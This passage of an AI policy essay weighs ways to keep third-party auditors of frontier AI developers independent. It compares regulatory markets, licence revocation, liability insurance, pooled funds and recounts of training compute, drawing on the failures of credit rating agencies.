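The best-known version of the idea Weil criticises comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, called regulatory markets, governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to check that companies meet them. Hadfield and Clark accept much of Weil's diagnosis. Their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), calls the rating agencies a cautionary tale and warns that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering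 their standards. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they add that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors, but they see the lack of formal government oversight as the main problem.

Evidence from after 2008 only partly supports this reply, because S&P relaxed its standards for commercial mortgage deals while under SEC supervision. But the SEC can't regulate the substance of ratings. An AI regulator that could declare a compute count wrong would be in a much stronger position, so the SEC's record isn't conclusive.

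*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that would give developers a reason to avoid lenient verifiers. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. If the government revokes a verifier's licence, every developer that the verifier certified loses this protection. Suppose companies A and B both use a lenient verifier, and B's model causes a major harm. Company A could then lose its protection over a model it had nothing to do with.

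Revocation directly addresses the race to the bottom, but only if the regulator is willing to use it. Withdrawing S&P's recognition before the crisis would have disrupted banks across the country. If perhaps three verifiers served a handful of leading developers, revoking one verifier's status might likewise strip protection from a third of the industry. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. He also suggests safeguards for verifiers' independence, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies, but developers would still pay the verifiers.

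Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, relies more on reputation. He defends the FRONTIER Act's rule that very large developers must hire a licensed verifier of their choice, and argues that no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. That is probably true, but a developer could still prefer a lenient verifier that was also fast, competent and cheap. King's stronger point is that a verifier could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work.

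Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, also relies on revocation when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competition will produce a race to the top, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory. The latter also criticises an OpenAI proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditors without government licensing or rules on financial independence.

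These defenders are closely connected. Ball's paper lists him as a fellow at both Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation, and Anthropic would be one of the companies under supervision. Ball and Weil are both listed as authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favors payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company. That paper warns that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, but the two sides may disagree less than their essays suggest.

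With compute audits, the defenders can't rely on accidents to expose bad work, because an undercount doesn't cause one. A regulator would find the undercount only by recounting. But Weil's objection is weaker too, because recounting a training run takes much less expertise than judging whether a model might help someone build a weapon. A small public office could check a sample of compute counts even if it couldn't replace the auditors. And if an auditor lost its licence, the regulator could order recounts for its other clients. These would be cheap enough to make the threat of revoking a licence believable.

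### Would an insurer care about the exact count?

Weil's alternative is to make AI developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the danger and loses customers if it overestimates it, so it has a financial reason to be accurate. His model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars. Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation, also began with the backing of fire insurers, in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might harm. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who never chose to use it.

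However, an insurer bases premiums on expected harm, and a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly safer than one trained with 1.03 × 10^26. Weil lists training compute among the things an insurer could use to set a premium, alongside safety tests and how widely the developer releases the model. The last two would usually be better guides to risk. The insurer might ask for a rough compute figure and accept a 5% error, even if that error decided whether a state law applied.

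The insurer would mind an undercount if the premium rose with compute. Weil mentions that insurers price workers' compensation on an employer's estimated payroll and adjust the bill once they know the actual figure. Suppose an AI insurer did the same, charging in proportion to compute, with a premium of $50 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A 5% undercount would cost it $2.5 million, easily enough to justify spending $60,000 to rerun an hour of training. But the insurer would count compute as its policy defined it, which might not match the legal definition, and it would gain from overcounting.

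Insurance is also weakest for the risks that compute thresholds mostly exist to address. Weil acknowledges that an extreme catastrophe would cost more than any insurer could pay, so for those risks the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

AIG had its own money at stake in CDOs and still needed a government rescue. Weil says that bearing risk isn't enough and that insurers also need the capital to pay for the losses they cover. That seems right, but then a regulator has to judge how large the losses could be, which is hard without expertise in AI.

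### Other ways to choose and pay the auditor

The main proposals cut different ties between the developer and the auditor. The last column is largely inference, since hardly anyone has tried these arrangements for AI:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that doesn't depend on the result | Developer | Developer | Auditor wants to be hired again |
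| Assignment by a public body | Public body | Developer, at a set price | Developer offers the auditor other work |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers together | Developers influence the fund |
| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers stay out |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer ignores small errors |
| Public inspectors | Regulator | Taxpayers | Political pressure, jobs with developers |
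| Back-checks | Regulator or fund | Regulator or fund | Both counts use the same false records |

A flat fee is the easiest reform and has the widest support. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators' pay should not depend on their findings and that they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* agrees but says these conditions aren't enough, because an auditor may still think that future work or access depends on a favorable finding. It calls for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. The American audit laws passed this year still let companies choose and pay their auditors.

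Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor would do more. This was the core of the Franken amendment, and Gujarat's trial combined it with flat fees and back-checks. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends independent assignment in the carbon credit market too, where the companies running emissions projects pick the auditors who approve their credits. An assigned compute auditor could still hope for consulting work from the developer, so auditors would also have to be banned from doing other business with the developers they audit.

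*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different company after a set period. Compute counts would use very little of that budget. But the plan would start through an industry body, and if contributions stayed voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessors could threaten to stop paying.

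The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act. The opt-in fee is less suitable for compute, because a company that reports compute just below a threshold would have little reason to join a scheme that might find it was above.

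Public inspectors would have no commercial tie to developers, but they would need salaries competitive with those at AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors a nonprofit overseer with government backing, partly because a nonprofit could pay more than the government does. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent of politics. An inspector under political pressure might be lenient with a favored company or harsh with an unpopular one.

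Back-checks can be added to any of these arrangements, and they suit compute particularly well. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a body overseeing auditors could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. A regulator could do this for every certified figure between 6.4 × 10^25 and 10^26, where the accounting choices in the earlier example could change the answer. If a dozen companies fell in that range each year and each recount reran two hours of training on 30,000 chips, the computing would cost about $1.4 million a year in total. The second auditor would need to work for someone other than the developer and be free to question the counting method as well as the arithmetic.

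For an auditor with five equal clients, recounts would have to raise the chance of exposure above 25%. If a recount detected shading only half the time, because some choices were defensible, the regulator would have to recount more than half of the doubtful figures. Recounting all of them would be safer and would still cost little.

None of this helps with companies that never enter the system. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that the government can require every company that wants to deploy advanced AI to work with at least one private regulator. A compute threshold that companies apply to themselves doesn't impose that requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers'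 behavior much. A spending test like the $50 million one would be harder to avoid.

### Leniency without a fee

Even an auditor that takes no money from a developer may depend on it for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers take part in safety evaluations voluntarily, so evaluators who want access to the next model may feel pressure to soften their conclusions about the current one. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that favors licensed verifiers, describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small organizations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

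AVERI, where *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author works, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It does accept credits for using the companies' models. Refusing cash removes most of the financial pressure, but a developer could still decline to invite AVERI back.

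How much this matters depends on what else the auditor does. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the organization's existence. An organization with other research to do can risk offending a developer much more easily than a firm that only certified compute, which couldn't work at all without the developer's logs.

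A legal right to see those logs would remove much of this pressure, but the developer could still answer questions slowly or hand over incomplete files. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason. This is unusually simple for compute, because the auditor can assume that every chip ran at full speed if the developer won't document its utilisation. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips running for 100 days would then count as 2.56 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the state threshold, so the developer would have a strong reason to produce its records. The law would have to require this rule, because a developer free to choose its auditor could otherwise hire one that didn't use it.
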